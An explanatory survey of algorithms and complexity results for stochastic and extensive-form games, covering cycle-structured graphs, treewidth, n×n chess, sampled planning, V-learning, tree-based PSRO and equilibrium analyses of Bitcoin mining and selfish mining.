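Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki (2014), in *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochastic Games*, use this method for any game that is certain to end. They keep halving the range until it contains only one fraction with a small enough denominator, instead of checking whether the strategies have settled. The value of a vertex is a fraction whose denominator is at most 6^(a/2) · q, where a is the number of chance vertices and q is a common denominator of the values at the endings. Here a = 3 and q = 10, so the denominator is at most 146. Two different fractions with denominators up to 146 differ by at least 1/146², so 15 halvings are enough to single out 8/15.

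The number of guesses grows in proportion to the number of chance vertices, and each guess takes one pass of backward induction. Solving a game with n vertices whose cycles all pass through one vertex therefore takes time of order n². If breaking all the cycles requires removing k vertices, the algorithm nests the searches, so that for each guess at one vertex's value it searches for the value of the next. For fixed k, this takes time of order nᵏ⁺¹, but the constant factor grows very quickly with k.

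### Few cycles, few forks and small treewidth

Auger and colleagues have faster algorithms for graphs with few cycles. Suppose the vertices form a single cycle, and the players can leave it at some vertices by moving to an ending. If nobody leaves under optimal play, one linear equation gives all the values. If Max leaves at some vertex, the algorithm finds it in two passes:

1. Force Max to leave at any Max vertex x that has an exit. This breaks the cycle, so backward induction solves the rest. Going round the cycle from x, let y be the next vertex where Max leaves in this solution.
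2. Force Max to leave at y instead, and solve the game again. The resulting values are correct.

Forcing a bad exit at x can only make staying on the cycle less attractive, so Max still leaves wherever leaving was right. Going forward from x, play therefore reaches y no later than the first vertex where leaving is right. The forced exit does not affect the values between x and that vertex, so leaving at y is also right. If the values from step 2 fail a check at y, Max should stay on the cycle, and the algorithm does the same for Min. The total time is proportional to n.

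A fork is a vertex with at least two outgoing edges that lie on cycles. If every player fork has two such edges, the algorithm tries both choices at each. It handles chance forks one at a time with a version of the two-pass method. With three player forks and three chance forks, its bound is 3,072 times the bound for a single cycle. The game above has one fork, H.

Having few forks is a stronger requirement than having one vertex on all the cycles. Suppose H leads to both vertices in the first of 20 two-vertex layers, each vertex leads to both vertices in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to H. There are more than a million cycles, and nearly every vertex is a fork. But all the cycles pass through H, so guessing H's value still takes quadratic time.

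Strategy iteration can also be fast on such graphs. Suppose each of Max's vertices has at most one outgoing edge on a cycle, while Min's and chance's vertices may have any number. Within a group of vertices that can all reach one another, Max then only has to choose at each vertex between leaving the group and continuing within it. Strategy iteration starts with Max leaving everywhere. Once it switches a vertex to continuing, it never switches back, because the value of continuing can only rise while the value of leaving stays fixed. It therefore stops after at most one round per Max vertex.

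Treewidth measures how close a graph is to a tree. Auger and colleagues considered it a more natural measure, but in 2014 they had no result even for graphs close to a single path. A graph has treewidth at most t if its vertices can be put into overlapping groups of at most t + 1, with the groups arranged in a tree so that every edge lies inside some group and the groups containing any given vertex are connected in that tree. Edge direction doesn't matter. The game above has treewidth 2, since H, P and R form one group, H, Q and S form another, and each ending shares a group with the vertex that leads to it.

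Treewidth can be small even when no small set of vertices breaks all the cycles. If a thousand triangles form a chain, with links in both directions between neighbours, breaking all the cycles requires removing at least one vertex from each triangle, but the treewidth is still 2. Conversely, a large grid whose edges all point right or down has a large treewidth, although backward induction solves a game on it in linear time.

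Chatterjee, Meggendorfer, Saona and Svoboda published an algorithm for graphs of small treewidth t in 2023. Its running time is of order (t · n² · log D) to the power t · log n, where log D measures the number of digits in the transition probabilities. This is quasi-polynomial for fixed t. The exponent comes partly from nested guessing. A graph of treewidth t has t + 1 vertices whose removal leaves pieces with at most half of the vertices each. Once an algorithm has guessed the values of these vertices, it can solve the pieces separately and cut them in the same way. After about log₂ n rounds, nothing is left to cut, so the algorithm has to store only about t · log n guesses at once.

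| Structure of the graph | Bound on the running time for n vertices |
|---|---|
| No cycles, or a single cycle with exits | n |
| k cycles | n · (k − 1)! · 4ᵏ⁻¹ |
| a chance forks and b player forks with two cycle edges each | n · a! · 4ᵃ · 2ᵇ |
| At most one cycle edge from each Max vertex | One linear program per Max vertex |
| k vertices that break all cycles, k fixed | nᵏ⁺¹ |
| Treewidth t | (t · n² · log D) to the power t · log n |

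For large graphs, the polynomial algorithm of 2026 has a better bound than the treewidth method because its exponent does not grow with n. The methods for graphs with few cycles still have much smaller exponents. For a graph with 1,000 vertices where removing one vertex breaks all cycles, n² is a million, whereas the 2026 algorithm's bound contains a factor of about n⁶⁰. State recursion also works when the players' interests are not opposed, a case that the 2026 algorithm does not cover.

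## Game trees too large to write down, 2000 to 2026

State recursion and the methods for graphs with few cycles start from a complete list of states. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but no computer could store every position. For such a game, it makes sense to measure running time against the length of the rules. Garrido-Merchán notes that an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree may be exponential in the length of the rules.

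### Games given by their rules

Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so asking how running time grows only makes sense for boards of n × n squares. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein analysed such a game in 1981. As the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes it, each side has one king, and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow as a fractional power of n. The problem is to determine who can force checkmate from any given position.

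Each square of an n × n chessboard is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. Counting whose turn it is, there are at most 2 · 13^(n²) positions, or about 4 × 10⁷¹ on an ordinary board. Kalmár's method of working backwards from checkmate visits each position and its moves once, so it takes time exponential in the size of the board.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, whether or not P equals NP. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof, which starts from another game whose winner was already known to be EXPTIME-complete to decide. Each player in that game has their own true-or-false variables and, on each turn, must change exactly one of them without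 making their own losing formula true. In the chess version, a small group of pieces represents each variable, and White can force a win exactly when the first player can in the original game.

The 2026 polynomial algorithm for turn-based games doesn't help with chess. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the state graph, but that graph is exponentially larger than the board. Kalmár's method could already solve the graph quickly relative to its size.

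The history tree is even larger. *Chess God's number grows exponentially* (2014) shows that getting from one position to another on an n × n board can take a number of moves exponential in a fractional power of n. A tree that branches at each of those moves has doubly exponentially many nodes. Limiting the length of a game does not necessarily make it easier to solve. *Regular Boardgames* (2017), which presents a language for describing the rules of board games, adds to chess a turn counter that stops play after as many moves as there are positions. For an ordinary board, that limit has only 72 digits, and deciding the winner on n × n boards is still EXPTIME-hard.

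Some games, such as five-in-a-row, end sooner. Every move fills a square, so a game on an n × n board lasts at most n² moves. Backward induction can then explore the tree one line of play at a time and discard each line after computing its result. This still takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, and Stefan Reisch proved in 1980 that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Sampling a small tree

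A player who cannot solve the whole game can still plan for the current state. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, gave a method for two players that needs only the payoff tables and a simulator, which draws a random next state for any state and joint action. For a state with T further stages to play, the method works as follows:

1. If T = 0, find an equilibrium of the state's payoff table and return the expected payoffs.
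2. Otherwise, draw m random next states for each joint action.
3. Apply the same method to each of them with T − 1 further stages, and average the payoffs it returns.
4. Add these averages to the current payoffs, find an equilibrium of the resulting table, and return it with its expected payoffs.

The players act on the equilibrium from step 4 and run the method again in the next state. If each player has n actions, there are n² joint actions, so the sampled tree has (n²m)ᵀ endings. This number does not depend on the number of states in the game, as long as m doesn't.

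To see why m can stay the same, suppose that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. An average over m samples has two sources of error. The sampled states may be unrepresentative, but the probability that this shifts the average by more than λ is at most e^(−λ²m). The payoffs returned for those states may also be wrong, by up to λ(T − 1) if sampling shifted no average further down the tree by more than λ. If sampling also shifts this average by at most λ, the total error is at most λT.

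The probability that any average in the tree is too inaccurate is at most about (n²m)ᵀ · n² · e^(−λ²m). The first factor grows only as a power of m, while the last shrinks exponentially, so a moderate m makes the product small. With λ = ε/(2T), an m of order (T³/ε²) · log(T/ε) + T · log(n/ε) is enough. The required m doesn't depend on the number of states, because only the averages in the sampled tree have to be accurate. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

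If every entry in a table is off by at most Δ, an equilibrium of that table is an approximate equilibrium of the true one, in which a player can gain at most 2Δ by deviating. By summing over the stages, Kearns and colleagues show that neither player can gain more than 2Tε by deviating in the whole game.

Sampling handles deep trees poorly because it takes time exponential in the horizon, whereas backward induction over pairs of state and stage takes time proportional to the horizon and to the square of the number of states. Even a single sample per joint action would give about 10⁵⁰ endings for the 83 seasons needed in the fishing game. The sample sizes in the proof are also very large. With two actions per player, T = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 200,000 samples per joint action, and the tree then has about 5 × 10¹⁷ endings.

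Both players must also use the same random samples. In the earlier table, the players get (4, 1) if both choose A, (1, 4) if both choose B and nothing otherwise. With different samples, one player could estimate the totals for A and B as 5.01 and 4.99, and the other could estimate them as 4.99 and 5.01. If each player then picks the equilibrium with the larger estimated total, one chooses A, the other chooses B, and both get nothing.

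### Learning the game by playing it

Without a simulator, players can learn only by playing the game. In the standard model, they repeatedly play a game of H stages from the same starting state, and each run is called an episode. The states form layers, one for each stage. Jin, Liu and colleagues (*V-Learning*, 2021) point out that game trees are the special case in which each state can be reached from only one state in the previous layer. In other games, different histories can lead to the same state, so players can pool what they learned from all of them.

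An obvious method is to estimate the payoff of every joint action in every state. But ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. V-learning avoids this by letting each player keep only one number V for each state and stage, an optimistic estimate of the payoff still to come. On the t-th visit, a player who receives r and moves to a state with the estimate V′ makes the update

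V ← (1 − α) · V + α · (r + V′ + bonus), with α = (H + 1)/(H + t).

The bonus shrinks with the number of visits, so rarely visited states look attractive. Recent visits count for more because they use better estimates of later stages. With H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. To choose actions, each player runs a separate learning algorithm for every state and stage, designed for payoffs that may change in any way between visits. No player needs to see the others' actions.

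In their final strategies, the players draw a random episode from their past play. At each stage they pick an earlier visit to the current state, favouring recent ones, and use the probabilities they had at that time. A shared random seed makes them all pick the same visit. This produces an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring the plan from the start. A different learning rule leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying even after seeing their own recommended action. In two-player zero-sum games, the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium without a shared seed.

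The following table gives the number of episodes needed for an error of ε, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1 at each stage. The example has ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten stages and ε = 1.

| Method or bound | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V-learning, coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA/ε² | 10⁸ |
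| V-learning, correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA²/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Earlier centralised method, either equilibrium | H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions | 10¹⁸ |
| Lower bound for every method | H³SA/ε² | 10⁶ |

In the same month, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gave a similar algorithm that needs H times as many episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. V-learning's output also depends on the history, unlike the output of the learning algorithm in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*.

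Researchers have since closed only part of the gap to the lower bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Q-FTRL algorithm matches it for two-player zero-sum games. The survey conjectures that the bound can also be reached with more players, but no known algorithm does so. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute even if one player controls all the transitions. It leaves open how many episodes the stage-dependent ones require.

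The number of episodes V-learning needs grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and special structure in the game has not yet lowered that power. In aggregative games, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a summary of everyone else's, such as total output. The algorithms for these games in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) and *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) still need on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

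### Learning without a shared seed

For a game with a single table, a shared seed is unnecessary. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over all the rounds, given what the others did. If every player uses a learning rule whose average regret falls to zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that this approach fails when the game has many stages:

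- With two players whose strategies depend only on the state and stage, no polynomial algorithm achieves vanishing regret for both, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial algorithm.
- With three players, the same is true even if strategies may depend on the history, provided that randomised polynomial algorithms can't solve all of PPAD either.
- If the rules are unknown, the number of episodes must grow exponentially with the number of players. This result needs no unproved assumption.

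The limits apply even if one central program knows the other players' strategies and chooses everyone's moves.

The proof uses a successful learner to find Nash equilibria. Suppose the players use K joint plans, one per episode, and randomise independently within each plan. If no player has regret, drawing one of the K plans at random gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof then takes any two-player payoff table and has the players play it many times within each episode.

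A player who considers deviating doesn't know which plan was drawn, but can watch the opponent's moves and give more weight to the plans that predicted them well. With K plans, the logarithmic score of these predictions over the whole episode is at most ln K worse than if the player knew the plan. For a million plans that is about 13.8, or 0.014 per stage in an episode of 1,000 stages. The player can therefore choose a nearly best reply at almost every stage. Since deviating in this way must not bring a gain, the plans are close to a Nash equilibrium of the table at most stages, and an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium by checking them.

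If plans can depend on history, players could deter such deviations by threatening punishment, as in the folk theorem. The three-player version therefore uses an argument like the one Borgs and co-authors used for repeated games.

This argument doesn't apply to V-learning's output, because its players draw a new past visit at every stage, and the resulting mixture contains far more plans than an algorithm could list. But the strategies that V-learning's players use during training can't all have vanishing regret unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

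Independent learners can still succeed, but slowly. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm whose error after K episodes is of order K^(−3/(3H+1)), where H is the number of stages. Changes to play in early stages alter how often the players reach later states, so the algorithm adjusts play slowly in early stages and quickly in later ones. With ten stages, halving the error takes about 1,290 times as many episodes.

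With a fixed discount factor, the horizon only needs to grow with the logarithm of the required accuracy, which makes the total quasi-polynomial. Yorulmaz and colleagues also show, under the same hypothesis about PPAD as Rubinstein's lower bound for tables, that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such equilibria with an error that shrinks as a power of the game's size.

### Building a tree out of learned strategies

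Another approach is to solve a small model of the game and enlarge the model where the solution is weak. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, keeps a short list of complete strategies for each player. As *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes it, the method simulates every combination of these strategies to fill in a payoff table, solves the table, trains a best reply to the solution for each player, adds these replies to the lists, and repeats. The table treats each strategy as a single move, so it leaves out the order in which players act and receive information.

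Konicki and colleagues use a tree instead. Each edge stands for a neural network, trained by deep reinforcement learning, that chooses a player's moves in the full game until that player's next decision in the tree. A single edge can cover many situations in the full game. The games in their 2025 experiments include hidden information, unlike most games in the previous sections.

If every new network became an option at every decision point, the tree would grow too fast, reaching up to 3,000 or 4,000 decision points after only five rounds. The method therefore adds each new network at only M decision points per player. It picks these points at random, favouring those where the network would raise the player's payoff most, taking into account how often play reaches them.

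In each round, the algorithm then finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the current tree by backward induction over whole subgames. It never solves the same part twice, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree for a fixed number of solver steps.

The solver for each subgame adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. It is guaranteed to find Nash equilibria only in two-player zero-sum games, and the test games are not zero-sum. Konicki and colleagues therefore measured how much a player could still gain by changing strategy in the worst subgame. This gain was smaller than with an ordinary Nash solver, by a factor of roughly a thousand in a bargaining game and about ten in an abstract card game.

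In the bargaining game, two players divide five to seven items over at most five rounds. Each has private values for the items and a private outside offer, and can reveal whether that offer is high or low. The tree version came closer to equilibrium than the table version even with M = 1. The longest run with a table took 80 hours and 20 gigabytes of memory, while runs with a tree took at most 38 hours and 12 gigabytes. M = 4 and M = 8 worked best, probably because a larger M spreads a fixed number of simulations over more paths.

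The evidence that subgame-perfect equilibria are better training targets than ordinary Nash equilibria is weaker. Konicki and colleagues compared the two for five values of M and two scoring methods. Subgame-perfect equilibria had a statistically significant advantage in three of the ten comparisons (p = 0.006, 0.007 and 0.021), and ordinary equilibria did slightly better in four others. None of the ten results would pass the simplest correction for multiple tests, which requires p below 0.005. Konicki and colleagues suggest that an equilibrium resting on empty threats may be easy to exploit in the full game, which would make it a poor training target.

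Subgame perfection also has little effect when hidden information leaves a tree with few subgames, as in the version of the Stop/Go game where player 2 can't see player 1's move. The same group's *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) therefore uses a stricter concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Players hold beliefs about what they can't see, and every choice must be optimal given those beliefs, even where no subgame starts.

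## Bitcoin mining as a game on a growing tree of blocks, 2016 to 2026

In the Bitcoin mining game, the state is the tree of blocks that the miners have built so far. The tree only grows, but state recursion can't solve the game because there is no final tree to start from.

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Its users share a public record of all payments, and miners extend it by adding blocks of new payments. To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes the whole network about ten minutes on average. The miner who succeeds earns newly created bitcoins and the fees attached to the payments. Each block names one earlier block as its predecessor, so the blocks form a chain if all miners build on the newest block. If some build elsewhere, the chain forks into a tree, and only one path through it can be the valid record.

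Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed in 2008 that miners should publish each block as soon as they find it and build on the end of the longest chain. Miners who do this are called honest, and game theorists asked when honest mining is in a miner's own interest.

### The mining game

Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016), in *Blockchain Mining Games*, treat mining as a stochastic game whose states are trees. Each node is a block labelled with the miner who found it, and each stage has three steps:

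1. Every miner chooses a block in the tree to build on.
2. Chance picks one miner, with probabilities equal to the miners' shares of the total computing power.
3. That miner adds a new block at the chosen place and decides whether to release it to the others.

At each level of the tree, only one block earns its finder a payment, which the model sets to 1. That block is the first at its level to have a descendant d levels further on, and the blocks that earn payments must form a path from the root. In Bitcoin, d = 100. Each miner wants to maximize its long-run share of all payments.

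The share matters because Bitcoin's software regularly adjusts the puzzles to keep the chain growing at a steady speed. A miner who makes other miners' blocks worthless slows the chain down, and the puzzles then become easier. Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) point out in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* that a larger share therefore also means more bitcoins in the long run.

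The model leaves out several features of real mining. Fees vary from block to block, but in 2016 they came to only about 1.33 per cent of the fixed reward. News of a block takes time to spread, so two miners sometimes extend the same block by accident, which happened about once every 60 blocks. In the model, exactly one miner succeeds at each stage and everyone hears of it immediately. *The Convergence Rates of Blockchain Mining Games* (2021) also rules out "in-and-out" strategies, in which miners switch off their machines for a while to reduce the total computing power.

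Complete information is a bigger simplification. A real miner can find a block and tell nobody. The other miners then have to guess how many blocks their rivals are hiding, and what their rivals believe about them. Kiayias and colleagues replaced this problem with two games of complete information:

- In the immediate-release game, every new block becomes public at once, so miners only choose where to build.
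- In the strategic-release game, miners must announce that they have found a block but may hold back the block itself. The others know that it exists but can't build on it until its finder releases it.

The strategic-release game has almost no counterpart in practice. It is meant to separate the question of when to release a block from the question of what the other miners know.

### From a tree to two numbers

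Once a block has earned its payment, the other blocks at its level can never earn one, and neither can any block built on them, so miners ignore those branches. The tree becomes a long trunk with a small tree at its end, at most d levels deep. This makes the immediate-release game finite, but with d = 100 it still has far too many states to list.

A second step reduces the state to two numbers. To check whether honest mining is an equilibrium, it is enough to find one miner's best reply when all the others are honest. Call this miner Miner 1, with a share p of the computing power. The honest miners all build on the same block, so they act like a single miner with share 1 − p, and at most two branches compete. The state is (a, b), where a is the length of Miner 1's branch since the fork and b is the length of the others' branch.

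If Miner 1's branch becomes longer, so that a = b + 1, the others switch to it and the state returns to (0, 0). Otherwise, Miner 1 either continues the race or gives up and builds on the others' branch. This is a Markov decision process with only about 5,000 states for d = 100. The reduction works only because the other miners follow a fixed rule, so it can be used to test whether honest mining is an equilibrium, but not to find equilibria in which several miners race each other.

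### A short fork

A score shows whether a race is worthwhile. Miner 1 gains 1 point for each of its blocks that ends up on the accepted chain and loses p points each time the longest branch grows by a level. Honest mining averages 0 points because Miner 1 then finds a share p of all blocks, so a strategy that averages more than 0 gives Miner 1 more than its fair share.

Suppose that p = 0.4 and the others have just found a block, so the state is (0, 1). Miner 1 can accept the block, which is worth 0 points from here on, or start a race by building next to it. Let Miner 1 give up at (0, 2), or as soon as the others have three blocks. Backward induction gives:

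- At (2, 2), Miner 1 finds the next block with probability 0.4 and wins three blocks. Either way, the longest branch grows by a level. The state is worth 0.4 · (3 − 0.4) + 0.6 · (−0.4) = 0.8.
- At (1, 2), a block for Miner 1 only evens the score and adds no level. The state is worth 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · (−0.4) = 0.08.
- At (1, 1), the state is worth 0.4 · (2 − 0.4) + 0.6 · (0.08 − 0.4) = 0.448.
- At (0, 1), racing is worth 0.4 · 0.448 + 0.6 · (−0.4) ≈ −0.06.

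Miner 1 should therefore accept the block. For a miner with p = 0.48, the same calculation gives 0.96, 0.21, 0.59 and 0.03, so racing is better than accepting. The two options are equally good at p ≈ 0.455. If a miner with 48 per cent of the power keeps racing in this way, and tries to replace the others' latest block after giving up, it receives 49.9 per cent of the payments.

Longer races help Miner 1 a little more. Kiayias and colleagues computed the smallest p at which deviating pays for several values of d:

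| Depth d at which Miner 1 must give up | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for p | 0.5 | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.422 | 0.42 | 0.418 |

### Why small miners stay honest

The thresholds in the table come from computation. Kiayias and colleagues also proved that honest mining is a Nash equilibrium of the immediate-release game if no miner has more than about 0.361 of the mining power, the solution of 2p² = (1 − p)³. They proved that honest mining is not a best reply for a miner with 0.455 or more.

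The proof for small miners starts from the probability that Miner 1 wins a race. To win from state (a, b), Miner 1 has to gain 1 + b − a blocks on the others. Even a miner who never gives up does this only with probability (p/(1 − p))^(1 + b − a). For p = 0.3, that is about 0.18 from (0, 1) and 0.08 from (0, 2).

Honest miners care only about which branch is longer, so at (0, 0) Miner 1 can copy any plan made for (1, 1). Miner 1 then wins just as often but gains one block fewer per win. The value of (1, 1) therefore exceeds that of (0, 0) by at most the probability of winning from (1, 1), which is at most p/(1 − p). Since play can move from (1, 1) to (1, 2), this also limits the value of (1, 2).

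Together, these limits imply that if Miner 1 raced on from (0, 2), that state would be worth at most

(2p² − (1 − p)³) / (1 − p)²

points. For p = 0.3 this is about −0.33. Giving up is worth at least 0, so Miner 1 gives up at (0, 2) whenever p is below 0.361. The last step shows that racing from (0, 1) can be optimal only if racing from (0, 2) is optimal too. Miner 1 therefore never starts a race.

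Above the threshold, the large miner can do better than mining honestly when the others are honest, but the others may then want to change their strategies too. Kiayias and colleagues left open which equilibria exist in that range. Vieille's existence theorem for two-player games does not apply directly even when there are only two miners, because a miner's payoff is a ratio of two averages rather than an average per stage.

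### Holding blocks back

In the strategic-release game, Miner 1 can be more than one block ahead without the others switching. Suppose p = 1/3 and Miner 1 has found the first block after a fork, so the state is (1, 0). Releasing the block is worth 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a point.

If Miner 1 hides the block instead, it finds the next one with probability 1/3 and leads by two. It can then safely keep its blocks hidden until the lead falls to one. This takes three stages on average, in which Miner 1 finds one more block and the others find two. Miner 1 then releases its three blocks, which replace the other two, for a score of 3 − 3 · 1/3 = 2. With probability 2/3, the others find the next block. This adds a level, which lowers the score by 1/3, and leaves a tie, which is worth 1/3, for a total of 0. Hiding is worth 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 0 = 2/3, the same as releasing.

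This is why selfish mining, the block-hiding strategy that Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer published in 2014, has a threshold of one third. With p = 0.4, hiding the block is worth at least 0.96 points and releasing it is worth 0.6.

Kiayias and colleagues proved that honest mining is an equilibrium of the strategic-release game if no miner has more than about 0.308 of the power. Their proof uses the limit p/(1 − p) for the value of a tie, which is higher than the true value. For p = 0.3, hiding the first block is then worth at most 0.668, compared with 0.7 for releasing it.

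The complete-information assumption does not affect this calculation as long as the other miners are honest, because honest miners respond only to published blocks, even if they know about hidden ones. It would matter if they reacted to what they knew or suspected about hidden blocks.

### Solving the selfish miner's problem numerically

Sapirshtein and colleagues computed nearly optimal strategies for a single attacker with a share α of the mining power. They added a parameter γ for how well connected the attacker is. When honest miners publish a block, the attacker can respond by publishing a hidden block of the same height, and a share γ of the honest power then builds on the attacker's block. The state needs a third entry, which records whether such a response is possible or already under way.

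The attacker wants to maximise its share of the accepted blocks, but standard algorithms for Markov decision processes maximise a sum or an average. Sapirshtein and colleagues solved this by guessing the best share, ρ. Each of the attacker's accepted blocks adds 1 − ρ to the score, and each accepted block from other miners subtracts ρ. This is the score from the short fork with ρ in place of p. If the best average score is positive, the guess was too low, and if it is negative, too high. They find the right ρ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

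The two branches can also grow without limit, so computing a solution requires a cut-off T. Sapirshtein and colleagues solved two finite problems with this cut-off. In one, the attacker must give up when either branch reaches length T, which can only lower the attacker's revenue and so gives a lower bound. In the other, the attacker receives more at that point than continuing could bring, which gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds shrinks to zero as T grows.

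With T = 95, the method finds a strategy whose revenue share is within 0.00001 of the best possible under the cut-off. The gap between this share and the upper bound limits how much the cut-off could reduce revenue, and it depends strongly on α. For most attackers the gap is very small. For an attacker with 47.5 per cent of the power and γ = 0, however, the strategy earns 80.2 per cent of the payments, while the upper bound is 90.5 per cent. That bound is no better than α/(1 − α), which holds because each of the attacker's blocks can replace at most one of the others'. The gap is wide when α is near one half because many races go beyond 95 blocks.

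The guarantee also depends on the code. *Efficient MDP Analysis for Selfish-Mining in Blockchains* (2020) presents a faster solver that reproduced the results, except that some of the revenues it computed exceeded the originals by more than the allowed error. In those cases, the original program had stopped too early, after a fixed number of iterations.

The optimal strategies earn only slightly more than Eyal and Sirer's. With 47.5 per cent of the power, their strategy earns 78.3 per cent of the payments. With exactly one third, where their strategy only breaks even, the optimal one earns 33.7 per cent. The difference comes mainly from continuing races while behind. With γ = 0 and about 35 per cent of the power, the attacker should give up at these points:

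| Attacker's blocks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up when the others have | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Better-connected attackers need less mining power, and with γ = ½ the threshold is 25 per cent. Eyal and Sirer had proposed that miners who see two branches of equal length should choose between them at random, which would cap the advantage of good connections. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that with γ = ½ this rule lowers the threshold to 23.2 per cent, because the attacker can then force a tie even without a block ready in advance.

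They also proved that, if news takes time to spread, every miner can gain by deviating from honest mining in some situation. Suppose that, in a long accidental fork, a miner has k − 1 blocks on one branch and the other miners have k on the other. Giving up would lose all k − 1 blocks. Finding the next two blocks would save them, and the miner gives up little by trying. Ignoring the delay itself, the chance of finding both is α², so trying is worthwhile if (k + 1) · α² is more than α, or k + 1 is more than 1/α. For a miner with 1 per cent of the power, this means a fork of 99 blocks against 100. Biais, Bisière and colleagues (2019), in *The Blockchain Folk Theorem*, examined 935 Bitcoin forks from March 2014 to December 2017 and found that 928 were one block long. The possible gain from deviating therefore has almost no practical importance for small miners, although it rules out honest mining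 as an exact equilibrium.

### Paying the next miner

Changing the payments can also keep large miners honest. *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward* (Koutsoupias, Lazos and colleagues, 2019) studies a variant in which a miner can attach an amount w to a new block, and whoever extends the accepted chain from that block collects it. The state becomes (a, b, c), where c records whether the last block before the fork carries such a payment.

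An honest Miner 1 collects the payment w whenever its block directly follows someone else's. With p = 0.4, this happens at 0.4 · 0.6 = 24 per cent of levels. A miner who wins a race replaces several of the others' blocks with its own, but only the first of its new blocks can collect a payment. At the same p, a miner who races every time it falls one block behind collects at no more than 20.3 per cent of levels. If w is large enough, the lost payments outweigh the gain from the extra blocks. Koutsoupias and colleagues proved that for every p below one half, some w makes honest mining Miner 1's best reply in the immediate-release game.

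| Game | Honest mining proved to be a best reply up to | Computed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0.361 | 0.418 |
| Immediate release, others pay w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strategic release | 0.308 | About 0.33 |
| Strategic release, others pay w | 0.344 | About 0.38 |

As a group, the small miners who make these payments would do better to pay nothing and put up with the races, because Miner 1 can still race if they pay and so earns at least as much with the payments as without them. But a very small miner who has just found a block will hardly ever find another, and only wants to keep this one. If this miner pays nothing, Miner 1 attacks the block, and with p = 0.44 the attack succeeds with probability at least 0.24. Paying w is better for the small miner as long as w is below about 0.14 of a block's reward.

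Koutsoupias and colleagues used this comparison to show that paying w and honest mining form a Nash equilibrium for p up to 0.44. They cut races off at eight blocks so that a linear program could find the necessary w. The equilibrium also requires that the small miners ignore any block with a payment other than w or 0, and that each has almost no computing power. In May 2018, according to Biais and colleagues, ten mining pools controlled about 86 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power.

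### Forks as equilibria

All these calculations assume that honest miners switch to the longest branch, without testing whether that is their best choice. Biais and colleagues let every miner choose which branch to extend. The "folk theorem" in their title is the common belief that miners always end up agreeing on one chain, and it is unrelated to the folk theorem for repeated games.

In one model, the state is the whole tree of blocks together with a random number between 0 and 1 that everyone observes but that affects nothing directly. At a random moment, each miner sells all the coins it has earned and leaves, and a new miner takes over. A block is then worth G(K), where K is the number of miners working on the chain that contains it. Blocks on a chain with at most one miner are worthless, and adding miners to a chain never lowers the value of its blocks. Each miner therefore wants to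 work where the others are working.

In one Markov perfect equilibrium, all miners extend the original chain forever. By the one-deviation principle, we only need to check a single departure. If a miner starts a fork, no one follows, so a block on that fork is worth nothing.

This equilibrium exists however much computing power a single miner has, whereas Kiayias and colleagues found that a miner with 46 per cent should deviate. In Kiayias and colleagues' model, honest miners follow a fork once it is longer, but in Biais and colleagues' model they ignore it. Biais and colleagues also count a miner's blocks instead of its share of all blocks, and they keep the difficulty of the puzzles constant in their basic model, so a miner gains nothing by making another miner's block worthless. This simplifies the analysis but removes the main reason for selfish mining.

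Because each miner wants to mine on the same chain as the others, the game has other equilibria too. Suppose all miners expect that, the first time the random number exceeds 0.999, everyone will go back six blocks and continue from there. When it happens, a miner who stayed on the old chain would mine alone and earn nothing, so everyone goes back. The miners who found the last six blocks lose their rewards, and nobody gains. The same argument works for any number of blocks, except that Bitcoin's standard software rejects forks that start before certain fixed checkpoints.

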